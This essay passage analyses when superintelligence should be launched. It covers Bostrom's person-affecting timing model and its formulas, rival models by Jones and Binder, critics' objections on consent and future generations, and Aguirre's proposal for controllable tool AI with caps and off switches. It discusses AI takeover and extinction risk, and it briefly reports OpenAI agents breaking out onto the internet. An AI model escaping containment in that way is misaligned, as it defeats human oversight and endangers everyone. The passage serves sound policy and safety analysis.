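None of these polls asked how many deaths a delay would be worth. Transhumanists have been counting those deaths for decades. In 1996 Yudkowsky told a mailing list about a new web essay whose "Interim Meaning Of Life" was "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" (Yudkowsky, 1996, *Sites*). He gave no number of deaths there, but by 2000 he was citing 150,000 a day.

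A daily death toll is also central to Bostrom's satire of Kass, *The Fable of the Dragon‑Tyrant* (2005). The dragon, which stands for ageing, eats 10,000 people a day at first and 100,000 by the end. The king builds railways to deliver the victims, yet goes to war against a tiger that has killed one farmer. Scientists later build a missile that might kill the dragon and offer to launch it a week early. The king realises that this would save 700,000 people, but a miss would set the project back some four years, so he tells them to check everything again.

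The numbers support the king's decision. A miss would mean four more years of delay and about 146 million more deaths, so a week of checking is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of a miss by even half a percentage point. But a failed superintelligence might kill everyone it was meant to save, which a missed missile would not do. Bostrom added that possibility to the calculation in 2026.

### Whose deaths count

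*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares building superintelligence to risky heart surgery. The patient may die on the operating table, but without the operation the disease will kill them. They can also wait for a better surgeon, at the risk of dying first. Bostrom rejects the comparison to Russian roulette because a person who refuses to play stays safe, whereas everyone now alive will eventually die if nothing changes, at a current rate of 170,000 people a day.

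*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* takes a person-affecting view, so it counts only people who already exist. It also leaves out what Bostrom calls "arcane" considerations, such as the moral status of digital minds and the possibility that we live in a simulation. In *Astronomical Waste*, which counted future generations, he had found that even millions of years of delay could be worthwhile. He meant to analyse timing from that perspective again, but according to a note above the LessWrong version of the newer paper, this "might never get done". The note also advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers. The economics blog Marginal Revolution publicised the paper in *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026), which reproduced the abstract, including its statement of the person-affecting limit.

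### Now or never

Bostrom first compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. He assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average, which is roughly global life expectancy (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). He also assumes that after a successful launch, medicine would hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that rate, people would live about another 1,400 years on average (1/0.0007).

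Suppose that launching has a probability x of killing everyone at once. People can then expect (1 − x) × 1,400 more years if they launch and 40 if they don't. Launching gives them longer lives on average if:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which means x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%

A person following this rule would accept a 96% chance of dying today for a 4% chance of living another 1,400 years. The acceptable risk is so high because 1,400 years is 35 times the 40 years the person would otherwise have left. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the highest acceptable risk would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33%. If life after the launch were also twice as good, it would be about 67%.

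These limits apply to the risk of extinction, not to the risk that the AI has the wrong goals. Bostrom points out that a misaligned superintelligence might leave some people alive, so the acceptable chance of misalignment could be higher still.

The risk below which launching is better than never launching is the same on any later date. Bostrom assumes a constant death rate before the launch, so people still alive in 2050 or 2080 will again have 40 years left on average, and they too will gain by launching if the risk is below about 97%. In this model, never launching is therefore best only if the risk never falls below that level.

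Counting the cost of delay in lives makes it very hard to justify never launching superintelligence, even for a pessimist. Suppose launching today carried a 99% risk, and research cut the remaining risk by only a thousandth each year. The best choice would be to wait 58 years and then launch at a 93% risk. By then, more than three-quarters of the people whose lives the model counts would have died.

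### How long to wait

To find the best launch date, Bostrom adds the years people live while waiting to the years they can expect afterwards. If they launch after t years, their expected remaining life is:

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt))/m₁

The expression before the plus sign counts life during the wait. The rest multiplies the chance of surviving the wait by the chance that the launch succeeds and by the 1,400 years that follow. E(t) is greatest at:

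t* = (1/r) ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

The symbols have these meanings:

- t* is the best time to wait, in years.
- p₀ is the probability that launching today would kill everyone.
- m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch, 1/40 or 0.025.
- m₁ is the yearly death rate after a successful launch, 1/1,400 or about 0.0007.
- r is the continuous rate at which safety research lowers the risk. If the risk falls by a fraction g each year, r = −ln(1 − g).
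- ln is the natural logarithm, and e is its base, about 2.718.

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, people should launch immediately.

If the initial risk is 50% and falls by 10% of its value each year, then r is −ln(0.9), or about 0.105, and the expression in brackets is about 2.68. Its logarithm is 0.987, and dividing that by 0.105 gives a wait of about 9.4 years. By then the risk has fallen to about 19%. Launching immediately would give people 700 expected years, while waiting would give them about 910, even though a fifth of them would die before the launch.

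With the same rate of progress, an initial risk of 20% gives a wait of about eight months, and an initial risk of 95% gives about 15 and a half years. The risk at launch is about 19% in all three cases. Rearranging the formula shows that the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r). This level does not depend on the initial risk, p₀, so a higher initial risk only means a longer wait to reach it.

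Delaying launch by a year saves some lives and loses others. When the risk from launching is 50%, another year of research lowers it by five percentage points. During that year 2.5% of people die, half of whom would have survived an immediate launch, so the loss is about 1.25 points and waiting is clearly better. Once the risk is down to 19%, the gain and the loss are both about two points, and further delay loses more lives than it saves.

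Long waits are best when safety progress is slow but steady. With an initial risk of 95%, the formula gives a wait of 31 years if the risk falls by 1% a year, but less than five years if it falls by 50% a year, because the work is soon done. (The table in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* lists 14.3 years for the slower case, apparently repeating the entry for an initial risk of 80%.) If the risk never falls, waiting achieves nothing, and launching at once is best because 95% is below the 97% limit.

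The model overstates how many people would die during a short delay. At its death rate of 2.5%, about 200 million people would die in the first year, but the actual toll is 170,000 a day, or 62 million a year. Bostrom chose the rate to match an average of 40 remaining years, whereas real death rates are low for most people now and rise as they age. Using today's actual rate of about 0.75% in the formula lengthens the wait in the 50% example from 9.4 years to about 20 and lowers the risk at launch to 6%. Twenty years is somewhat too long, because people now alive would be older and dying at a higher rate by then. Still, the correction is large enough to show that 9.4 years is not a precise estimate.

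### Caring less about distant centuries

The 97% limit assumes that a year in the thirty-fifth century is worth as much as next year. Bostrom also considers people who discount the future, meaning they care less about years that are further away. At a discount rate of 3% a year, 40 expected years are worth about 18 and 1,400 are worth only about 33. The longer life is then worth less than twice as much as the shorter one, so the highest risk worth taking in a choice between now and never falls from 97% to about 44%. The 44% figure follows from Bostrom's equations, though he does not state it.

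Discounting has less effect on the waiting time if safety improves at a reasonable pace. It replaces m₀ + r in the formula with m₀ + r + ρ, where ρ is the discount rate. With an initial risk of 50% falling by 10% a year, this adds about two years to the wait. But if the risk falls by only 0.1% a year, people who don't discount should launch immediately, while those who discount at 3% should wait 142 years. A wait that long amounts to a permanent ban for people alive today, since none of them can expect to survive it.

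Bostrom then supposes that life after a successful launch would be twice as good as life now. This shortens the wait, since impatient people also want the better life to start sooner. Making that life thousands of times better would shorten the wait only a little further, because people would still have to survive the launch to enjoy it.

Risk aversion lengthens the wait again. Few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them immediately, which suggests that they value the second half of a long life less than the first. Bostrom represents this by raising the total value of a person's remaining years to the power 0.74, a typical estimate from health economics. Doubling that total makes it only about 1.67 times as valuable.

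The table shows the best wait when the risk falls by 10% a year. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

| Assumption | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All years count equally | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 3% yearly discount rate | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 17.4 years |
| Life is twice as good after success | None | 6.7 years | 12.8 years |
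| Risk aversion | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 14.1 years |

With all these assumptions and an initial risk of 50%, people would launch at a risk of about 21%. This is slightly higher than in the basic model, so the added assumptions do not make the recommended launch safe by ordinary standards.

### A pause close to the launch

Safety research may not progress at a constant rate. Bostrom expects a "safety windfall" once AGI exists, because researchers could then test the actual system and use it to help with their work. He assumes the risk would fall at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, then by 25% over the next year, and more slowly after that.

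In one of his scenarios, AGI is five years away and the risk falls by 10% a year until then. If launching today would carry a 50% risk, the best pause is 1.3 years from when AGI becomes available, just long enough to cover the periods of rapid progress. The risk would then be about 15%. With an initial risk of 20%, the best pause is under four months.

In Bostrom's model, if people could also choose when AGI arrived, they would often hurry towards it. In the same scenario with a 20% initial risk, they would develop AGI immediately, pause for 1.3 years and launch 3.7 years earlier than they otherwise could have. He sums up the strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The strategy depends on the windfall, and those rates are illustrative, not measured. He also assumes that the danger of AI takeover arises only at launch, so researchers in the model can study a dangerous AGI without any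 risk that it escapes.

Bostrom also considers what happens if nobody knows how dangerous the system is. Each time research cuts the risk by another fifth, the researchers test the system, and its chance of failing equals its current risk. A system with a 90% chance of killing everyone would usually fail, but one with a 20% chance would usually pass. In the scenario with AGI five years away, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.5 to 3 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. In another scenario, testing shortens the pause by about two years and slightly raises the risk, because a little more safety no longer justifies the extra wait.

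These results favour a pause that ends when the evidence is good enough over one that ends on a fixed date. But the tests help only if the people in charge are willing to act on them. Bostrom also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good, and says the paper does not by itself support any particular policy.

### People with little time left

People with different life expectancies would disagree about the best launch date. If we apply the formula to individuals, again with a 50% risk falling by 10% a year, someone who expects to live another 10 years should want to launch in about four months, while someone who expects another 60 should want to wait nearly 13 years. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has about the death rate that Bostrom assumes after a successful launch, so they would lose almost no life expectancy by waiting until ageing began to raise that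 rate.

Many policymakers give extra weight to benefits for the worst off. Bostrom argues that this would favour an earlier launch. Old and sick people have less time to wait, and poor or miserable people have less to lose if the launch fails and more to gain if it succeeds. He says that shorter life expectancy in poor countries outweighs the extra time their younger populations would otherwise have.

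The answer changes if people need only a certain amount of life, which Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, using 70 years as an example. On this view, an extra thousand years is worth much less, and the young are the worst off because they have not yet had their 70 years and would lose the rest if a launch failed. The best launch date would then be significantly later.

Bostrom rejects the full cup view because he thinks people confuse old age with the illness and loneliness that now often come with it. He cites a study in which more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 or over would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. This is good evidence that old people want to keep living even in poor health, but weaker evidence about whether they would value the thousandth year of a life as much as the eightieth.

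### If medicine improves without superintelligence

Delay causes fewer deaths if people can live longer in the meantime. Bostrom gives the example of a breakthrough that reduces age-related decline by 90% within five years. Waiting 50 years for superintelligence might then cause no more deaths than waiting less than 10 years would without it. Most people alive today could expect to see the launch, and it would be much safer.

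He also tests a more extreme case, in which the death rate falls to 1/1,400 a year once AGI is available, even before anyone launches it. With AGI five years away and an initial risk of 50%, the best pause rises from 1.3 years to about 6. By then safety research has slowed and people are still impatient for a better life, which keeps the pause from growing much longer. The pause reaches 41 years in a scenario where AGI is available immediately, the initial risk is 95%, and people discount the future at 1.5% a year.

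If AGI instead made the world more dangerous before the launch, such as by helping terrorists create biological weapons, people would have a reason to pause for less time. Bostrom considers this more likely than a sudden fall in deaths, since new treatments need long clinical trials and take time to spread. But doubling the death rate shortens most of the pauses only modestly.

### Wealth and survival in Jones's model

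The Stanford economist Charles Jones started with money instead of years of life in *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), a working paper that *American Economic Review: Insights* published in 2024. In the simpler of the paper's two models, AI makes the economy grow by 10% a year but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction, and people choose how long to use it.

Jones estimates that Americans value a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year. Using AI for another year is worthwhile as long as this ratio is smaller than the growth rate divided by the yearly extinction risk. With 10% growth and a 1% risk, people should continue until the ratio reaches 10. With the same growth and a 2% risk, the limit is 5, and they should stop immediately because the ratio is already about 6. Jones describes both risk figures as "completely made up".

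How soon the ratio reaches 10 depends on how quickly the benefit of extra money shrinks as people get richer, which economists measure with a number called γ (gamma). If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, however rich someone already is. People would then use the AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, money can add only a limited amount of wellbeing. People would then stop using the AI after four and a half years, when they were 57% richer and had taken a 4% risk of extinction.

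The other model has a single extinction risk at the start, which makes it easier to compare with Bostrom's. With γ at 2, people should accept a risk of up to 4.9% for growth of 10% a year. Even infinite wealth would justify a risk of only 7.1%. But if the AI also halved the death rate, doubling life expectancy from 100 years to 200, the limit for 10% growth would rise to 29%. Extra years of life lose value more slowly than extra money does, so most of the case for taking a large risk comes from the hope of living longer.

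Jones counts future births, which Bostrom's person-affecting calculation leaves out. If AI brings infinite wealth but no improvement in life expectancy, giving the future more weight lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1%. If AI also halves the death rate, the extra weight raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because all the later generations would live longer too. Jones points out that in his model, a 10% chance of extinction is no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people would disagree and accept less risk than his figures suggest.

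Jones left safety research out of the model, although he noted that it might make a delay worthwhile. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, extended Jones's model to include decisions about pausing. In August 2025 Houlden corrected an error in the code, which had stopped searching before it found the best answer. In the corrected version, some pauses were worthwhile.

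### Binder's rule for humanity as a whole

Bostrom cites a simpler timing model that Damon Binder published in 2021. Binder wanted to maximise humanity's chance of surviving and achieving its potential, so he counted the risk of extinction during the wait and ignored individual deaths. In his model, people should wait as long as the proportional yearly growth in the chance of a successful launch exceeds the yearly risk of extinction from other causes, and launch when the two are equal.

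If the background risk of human extinction is 0.1% a year and the danger from AI falls by 10% a year, people should launch superintelligence when the danger has fallen to about 1%. Starting from 50%, they would wait about 38 years, compared with 9.4 in Bostrom's basic model. The two rules have almost the same mathematical form. The wait is shorter in Bostrom's model mainly because it uses a 2.5% yearly chance that a person now alive dies instead of a 0.1% yearly chance that humanity dies out.

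Never launching superintelligence does even worse in Binder's model than in Bostrom's. If the background risk always stays above some minimum, humanity will eventually die out unless it launches, so launching with any chance of success is better than never launching. This conclusion depends on the assumption that people could never eliminate the background risk without superintelligence.

Binder also warned that governments and companies may care more about their own survival than about humanity's. A government that saw a 1% chance each year of its own destruction would, by the same rule, launch at a risk of about 9%. If researchers published a technique that cut the risk from 12% to 5%, the government would launch immediately, although humanity would do better to wait until the risk reached 1%.

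## Do deaths during a delay justify accepting the risk?

Bostrom's critics mostly accept his daily death toll and the possibility that a superintelligence might prevent many of those deaths, but they dispute what follows. The toll alone doesn't favour haste. About 62 million people would die during a year of waiting, but the delay can still save more living people than it loses if safety research makes enough progress in that time.

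### The same people

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that rushing would save nobody, because superintelligence "kills exactly the same people" that its builders hoped to cure. They reject the idea that we must build it now or never, and think sick people have better odds with ordinary medical research, narrow AI that speeds up that research, and brain preservation.

Much of this disagreement is about probability. If the risk today is 99% and falls by 1% of its value each year, the best choice under Bostrom's basic model is also to wait, for about 35 years. The best choice after that is to launch superintelligence, even though the risk would still be about 69%. Yudkowsky and Soares call it "madness" to accept that superintelligence would probably kill everyone and still take the gamble. So even if Bostrom adopted their estimate of the danger, they would agree only about the next three decades.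 After that they would disagree about values, because they differ on how much risk to everyone is acceptable for a chance of much longer life.

### Preserving the dying

Brain preservation, also called cryonics or biostasis, means treating a person's brain soon after legal death in the hope of reviving them later. *Physician estimates of the feasibility of preserving the dying for future revival* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2026) describes two main methods. One cools the tissue to very low temperatures, with chemicals that limit ice damage. The other uses aldehydes, which lock proteins in place so that they don't decay. Organisations have preserved several hundred people, and nobody has revived any of them.

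The hope depends on memory and personality lying in the brain's physical structure rather than its continuous activity. Surgeons sometimes cool patients until the heart stops and the brain is electrically silent, and *Structural brain preservation*, a 2024 review, points out that these patients keep their long-term memories. In one experiment, worms also remembered what they had learned after being frozen and revived. But *Extending biostasis to pregnancy* notes that nobody has independently replicated this result, and that the worm has about 300 neurons, compared with roughly 86 billion in a person.

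Experts are divided about whether structure is enough. In *What are memories made of?*, Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025) surveyed 312 neuroscientists. Their median estimate was a 41% chance that a successfully preserved brain would keep enough information to decode at least some long-term memories, but the answers clustered around 75% and 10%. Fewer than one in ten of the scientists invited took part, and one of the three researchers works for the European Biostasis Foundation, so the team has a stake in the results. In the later survey, 334 American physicians gave a median estimate of 25.5% for the chance that an ideally preserved brain would keep enough of a patient's memory and personality to make revival possible.

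Neither figure is the chance of being revived, which also depends on the brain's condition when preservation begins and on how long it stays safely stored. Under current practice, the procedure can begin only after a doctor declares death, by which time clots may have formed and damage may have begun. The organisation storing the brain also has to last until revival is possible. The neuroscientists' median date for emulating a human brain on a computer, one possible route to revival, was around 2125. If half of all preservations go well, 41% of those keep enough information, half of those brains stay safely in storage, and there is an even chance that someone later can and will revive them, the overall chance is about 5%. Apart from the 41%, these numbers are illustrative.

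A 5% chance that preservation works is better than a launch with a 99% risk of killing everyone, but much worse than a launch with a 50% risk. Judged by the odds alone, Yudkowsky and Soares's advice to sign up for preservation is therefore good only if they are roughly right about the danger. But preservation also has the advantage of not risking anyone else's life. In the LessWrong discussion of Bostrom's paper, one commenter pointed out that an argument for accepting a very high risk of extinction is an even better argument for cryonics.

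Bostrom largely agreed, saying that progress in cryonics, or better still in anti-ageing medicine, would be a good reason to wait longer for superintelligence. He saw a "somewhat decent chance" that existing cryonics methods already preserve enough, but he thought that the social obstacles were formidable and that almost nobody signs up. For now, preservation can change the odds for a few people but hardly affects the 62 million deaths a year.

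### Caring about people who don't exist yet

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected to leaving out future generations. He argued that an earlier generation following the same reasoning would have gambled everything on a tiny chance of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. If people in 1800 could have taken a 96% risk of extinction for a 4% chance of living 1,400 years, the basic model would have favored accepting, and probably nobody now alive would have been born. Habryka called the view "deeply sociopathic" and compared it to that of a person who wants to live and doesn't care whom they kill.

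Another commenter thought this unfair, since many people hold person-affecting views as an account of altruism. That seems right. The model gives a stranger's life the same weight as one's own, so it isn't selfish, although it gives no weight to whether anyone lives after the present generation.

Bostrom replied that the person-affecting view might be one component of a more plausible view, or one voting bloc in a "moral parliament", in which several ethical theories share influence over a decision. He was not endorsing it as the whole truth. If ethics is complicated, he wrote, people may have to "isolate and analyze one element at a time". His earlier papers had analyzed the impersonal view on its own, and he asked whether Habryka would condemn those too. Habryka said he wouldn't, because he found their starting point much closer to good decision-making.

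Habryka and Bostrom also disagreed about how governments behave. Habryka pointed to rules for storing nuclear waste over hundreds of years. Bostrom answered that governments spend far more on present comforts and often leave their successors in debt. Both can be right, but neither point shows that governments are indifferent to extinction, since a politician who gives little weight to the year 2200 might still be horrified to learn that nobody would be alive then.

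Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, made a separate objection that applies even if only living people count. He argued that people want their children to have happy lives, the world not to end, and to live in a world they understand, and that a calculation of years of life and their quality misses most of this. Bostrom replied that he had discussed love for children, which favours waiting, and that love for elderly parents favours going ahead sooner, so the two might roughly cancel out. He left the wish for the world to continue to a possible later analysis of extinction risk, and thought AI could help people understand the world by explaining it.

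The postponement matters more than Bostrom's reply suggests. If a living grandmother wants humanity to outlast her, a person-affecting view that respects preferences has to count that wish now, because she already exists. The strength of such wishes is partly an empirical question. One commenter cited falling birth rates and a study by Stefan Schubert and colleagues, in which most people did not find extinction uniquely bad when asked in the plainest way. Far more people in the study did find it uniquely bad when told that the survivors would go on to a very good future.

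Even a modest concern for later generations can change Bostrom's results. A commenter reran the basic model for people willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy to make humanity safer. With a 20% initial risk falling by 10% a year, the wait before launch rose from eight months to 11 years, and life expectancy fell from 1,120 years to about 1,008. By the model's formula, the risk at launch would fall from about 19% to about 6%. The commenter assumed the 10% sacrifice and didn't show that people would make it.

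### Is 97% a bargain anyone would accept?

Bostrom says in a footnote that the risk in his model can also mean the expected share of humanity that dies at launch. A commenter used this to restate the basic model's 97% risk limit as an offer to kill 97% of people for certain and give the other 3% lives of 1,400 years. In the model, this offer is equivalent to a 97% chance that everyone dies. Most people would find the offer monstrous, and the commenter argued that Bostrom's gamble is worse, because under the offer the surviving 3% could at least have descendants.

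Bostrom replied that the model shows only when a launch raises life expectancy, and that calling a 97% risk "acceptable" on that basis could be highly misleading. His later models add risk aversion and other considerations. He also suggested that killing a random group might be wrong in a way that allowing technology to progress is not, and that some people object to such unequal outcomes. These distinctions are reasonable, but they come from outside the model. The first also raises the question of whether launching a system with a known chance of killing everyone is closer to killing or to allowing progress.

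Other commenters questioned the model's assumption that everyone would either die or live a long life. One feared that people who controlled a superintelligence might keep everyone else in permanent servitude. Another doubted that everyone would receive the treatments. If only one person in ten did and the rest lived as long as they do now, average life expectancy after a launch would be 176 years, and the limit would fall from 97% to about 77%. Someone who shared Bostrom's values could therefore reach a much lower limit by disagreeing with him about what would happen.

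### Häggström's complaint

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström accuses Bostrom of a motte-and-bailey argument, in which someone leaves readers with a bold claim but retreats to a modest one when challenged. Bostrom can answer any critic by saying that he was only working out what one view implies. Häggström thinks Bostrom should also take responsibility for what he chose to publish now and what he put off and may never publish.

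The paper's wording partly supports this charge. Its conclusion says without qualification that building superintelligence should be compared to surgery rather than Russian roulette. The version on Bostrom's website says "it becomes clear" that developing superintelligence reasonably soon would raise people's life expectancy, while the LessWrong version says only that this "becomes plausible". But both versions state near the beginning that the analysis is limited to a person-affecting perspective, and both say that it does not by itself support any particular policy. When Kulveit predicted that people would quote the paper misleadingly, Bostrom conceded this was plausible and said he had no particular talent for staying "on message".

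Häggström also doubts that people want what the model maximises. He guesses that the average person would accept less than a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in exchange for living to 1,000, or would question the sanity of whoever asked. This is only a guess, but Bostrom has no survey showing the opposite. Häggström adds that it is paternalistic to overrule such answers on the grounds that people misunderstand their own interests, when everyone's lives are at stake.

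### Barnett's defence of the living

Matthew Barnett, a cofounder of the AI company Mechanize, welcomed the paper and would go further than Bostrom. He argued that a pause would probably do grave harm to billions of living people, including LessWrong's readers and their parents, by delaying medical progress. He objected to the impersonal view because, if 10²³ possible people each carry significant moral weight, everyone alive today counts for almost nothing by comparison. He wrote that he would reject any such ethics even if he thought AI was more dangerous.

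This is a serious objection to adding up possible lives as *Astronomical Waste* does, but a weaker one to giving future generations some weight without letting their numbers decide everything. Barnett also admitted that his case for going faster depends largely on the risk being low. He and Yudkowsky therefore disagree about both facts and values, and evidence of a high risk could undermine Barnett's policy without changing his view of whose lives matter.

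### A 50-year delay under each view

Suppose a 50-year delay would cut the risk of extinction at launch from 20% to 5%. The two views rank it in opposite ways:

| | Launch now | Wait 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of extinction at launch | 20% | 5% |
| Expected further years for a person alive today | 1,120 | About 410 |
| Chance that humanity survives the wait and the launch | 80% | About 90% |

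The person-affecting result comes from Bostrom's basic model, in which people have a remaining life expectancy of 40 years before a launch and 1,400 years after a successful one. Only 29% of people now alive would survive the 50-year wait. The impersonal result assumes a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction from other causes and a halt that ends on time. It ranks the options by humanity's chance of reaching a long future, because the starlight left unused during those 50 years is a negligible loss.

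Both rows use the same estimates of the danger from AI, so better estimates would not necessarily make them agree, but other facts could. On the person-affecting view, waiting would be better if about 81% of people now alive survived the 50 years, or if everyone who died had a roughly 75% chance of revival after a successful launch. On the impersonal view, launching now would be better if the yearly risk from other causes were above about 0.34%, or if there were more than an 11% chance that the halt never ended and a future without superintelligence were worth nothing.

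Someone who holds a mixture of the two views has to decide how much weight to give each. With these numbers, people would choose the 50-year delay only if they valued humanity's survival at more than about 6,900 years of their own life, nearly five times the long life they hope for. A parent might well value it that much, but the calculation doesn't show whether they should.

### Who may take the risk?

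A heart patient accepts the risk of surgery only for themselves, but launching a superintelligence would put everyone at risk. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who offers to save five minutes by jumping an opening drawbridge, at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. The driver asks the passengers first, but Häggström says that Sam Altman has asked few or none of the eight billion people whose lives OpenAI may be risking. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly complain that nobody has asked the sick whether they would endanger their families for a cure.

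Medical consent is hard to extend to a whole planet. If every person had a veto, one refusal would stop any large project, and Häggström accepts that this would have halted much of the progress that made people rich. If agreement doesn't have to be unanimous, some people bear the risk without consenting. He therefore asks for collective consent through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. In his reply to Bostrom, he sets the minimum at a solid majority of the world's population, but no such vote has taken place.

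People also differ in how much risk they would accept. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls the highest acceptable probability of extinction a person's "Faust parameter" and puts his own at 2%, partly because AI might save humanity from other dangers. Häggström warns against applying such a number separately to each new model. If each release carried a 2% risk, extinction would be more likely than survival after 35 releases.

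Bostrom's paper doesn't discuss consent, which Häggström calls shockingly elitist. On LessWrong, Bostrom said that the patient in his comparison presumably makes the final decision, and that one can analyse the consequences of a choice without settling who should make it. He expected the actual decision to come from processes that are not "maximally legitimate". His argument justifies doing the calculation, but it doesn't give a company permission to act on the result.

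Barnett replied that a ban also imposes deaths. He argued that someone who stops a life-saving operation by holding a gun to the surgeon's head harms the patient, and that a government that forcibly delays a cure does the same. A critic answered that delayed progress is a lost benefit, and that a cancer patient can sue a factory that released a carcinogen but not a scientist who retired a year before finding the cure. Barnett said the retired scientist merely declines to help, while a ban blocks people who are trying to help.

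He is right that a government enforcing a ban shares responsibility for its effects. But the gunman in his example stops an operation on one patient, who presumably wants it, whereas launching a superintelligence might also kill people who refused the risk, including healthy children. Preventing someone from taking that risk with other people's lives is different from withholding treatment, even if some patients die as a result. How much the difference matters is a question of values, and the answer may depend on the odds. Many people who would forbid a launch at a 20% risk might think it cruel to forbid one at a risk of one in a billion.

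## How much of the hoped-for future is possible without superintelligence?

In comparing a ban to a gunman who stops an operation, Barnett assumes that only superintelligence can perform the operation. If human researchers with better tools could find the same cures, a ban would delay treatment but not prevent it permanently. Humanity would then lose much less by never building superintelligence than Bostrom and Yudkowsky suppose.

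### Aguirre's tools

Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, offers a detailed plan for getting the benefits of AI without superintelligence. He sorts AI systems by three properties:

- Autonomy is the ability to carry out tasks with many steps without much human oversight. Self-driving cars have it.
- Generality is the ability to handle many kinds of task, including ones that nobody trained the system for. GPT-4 has it.
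- Intelligence means matching human experts at whatever the system does best. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, has it.

He wants to keep out systems that are strong in all three, which could replace people entirely, and calls the rest "tool AI". His proposed rules get stricter as a system gains more of the properties. Many require a safety case, an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use.

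| System | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|
| Strong in none of the three | No requirement | No requirement |
| Strong in one | No requirement | Depends on risk and use |
| Strong in two | Registration with a national authority | Approved safety case and independent audits |
| Strong in all three | Approval of a safety and security plan | Safety case guaranteeing a low risk of major harm, and an off switch that nobody can remove |
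| Any system above the computing caps | Prohibited until countries agree to lift the caps | Prohibited until countries agree to lift the caps |

The caps are 10²⁷ operations for training and 10²⁰ operations a second for running a system. The training cap is a thousand times the limit Scher and colleagues propose. Below the caps, developers could build a system with all three properties if they could prove their case. Aguirre expects legal liability to deter most companies from trying. Developers would have to pay for any harm, even if they had not been careless, and executives could face criminal penalties for the worst misconduct.

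The essay's chapter *Engineering the future* explains what keeps an AI tool under control. People make the important decisions, and anything the system does by itself comes with a guarantee that states the chance of failure and gives a reason to believe that number. Developers could also combine several limited systems into a more capable one whose workings people can follow.

Aguirre thinks such tools could deliver "(almost) everything humanity wants". He argues that the world already has biologists and chemists, so it needs AI that helps them rather than replaces them. Narrow systems can also use little computation. AlphaFold used about a hundred-thousandth as much as GPT-4. Hardin reports that the Future of Life Institute took the same position when it launched its 2025 Statement, calling for controllable tools that solve specific problems in health, energy and education. Foresight Institute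 has published a scenario of a future built on such tools.

Aguirre concedes that curing all diseases would take longer this way, and calls this "a real cost". If some great benefit does require AGI, he says, people can wait until they can build it safely, and "almost everyone will still get to reap the rewards". That is true if "everyone" includes people not yet born, but if the wait lasts for decades, many people alive today would die first.

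### Where a tool ends

Aguirre admits that it may be hard to build a very capable general system that nobody can easily make autonomous. Writers who like his scheme don't always apply it as he does. *What if we just…didn't build AGI?* counts GPT-4 as both intelligent and general, while Aguirre lists it as an example of a system without strong intelligence.

Products have also become more autonomous. *Quo Vadis?* (2026), a paper on AI in science, distinguishes assistants, which respond to a researcher's requests, from agents, which pursue research goals independently. It places them on a continuum because some products called assistants, such as ChatGPT Deep Research, already do some of what agents do. The OpenAI agents that broke out onto the internet were probably well past Aguirre's threshold for autonomy. Choosing tool AI in 2026 would therefore mean restricting some existing systems.

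This also affects what counts as evidence. A discovery by a general-purpose agent working mostly alone shows what AI below superintelligence can do, but not what Aguirre's tools can do. Drugs that people develop with specialised programs are a better test of those tools.

### A drug found with AI

In July 2026, Insilico Medicine (2026) announced a Phase 3 trial, usually the last stage before approval, of the drug rentosertib. The drug treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and typically kills people within two to four years of diagnosis. One of the company's AI programs analysed data from scarred tissue and the scientific literature, and identified the protein TNIK as a target. Another program designed a molecule to block it.

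In an earlier trial with 71 patients, those who took 60 milligrams once a day could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more air after 12 weeks, while those on a placebo lost 20 millilitres. Each of the four groups had only about 18 people, so the Phase 3 trial will follow 320 patients for a year.

AI sped up only part of this work. The company's chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, said AI can produce a drug candidate in 9 to 18 months, but "after that, you're moving with the speed of traffic" (Proffitt, 2026, *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug*). The company identified TNIK in late 2019 and hopes for approval in September 2030, nearly eleven years later. By the company's own comparison with conventional methods, AI typically saves one to three years of early research.

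A superintelligence might also have to wait for trials, since people would want a treatment tested before taking it. The gap between tools and superintelligence may therefore be smaller in medicine than in fields where researchers can check an answer immediately. But most drugs that enter human trials fail. A system that understood the body well enough to predict which drugs would work could save far more time than one that only designs candidates faster.

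### What it does not show about ageing

Zhavoronkov ultimately wants to treat ageing itself, and in September 2026 his company published a study suggesting that rentosertib might help. According to The Next Web's *Insilico says its AI-designed lung drug lowered biological age markers*, 42 of the 71 patients had agreed to let researchers measure the proteins in their blood. The researchers entered the measurements into six "ageing clocks", models that estimate a person's biological age or risk of death. The Star's *Early data indicates an AI-generated drug could slow ageing* (2026) reports that the drug reduced the markers of age on all six.

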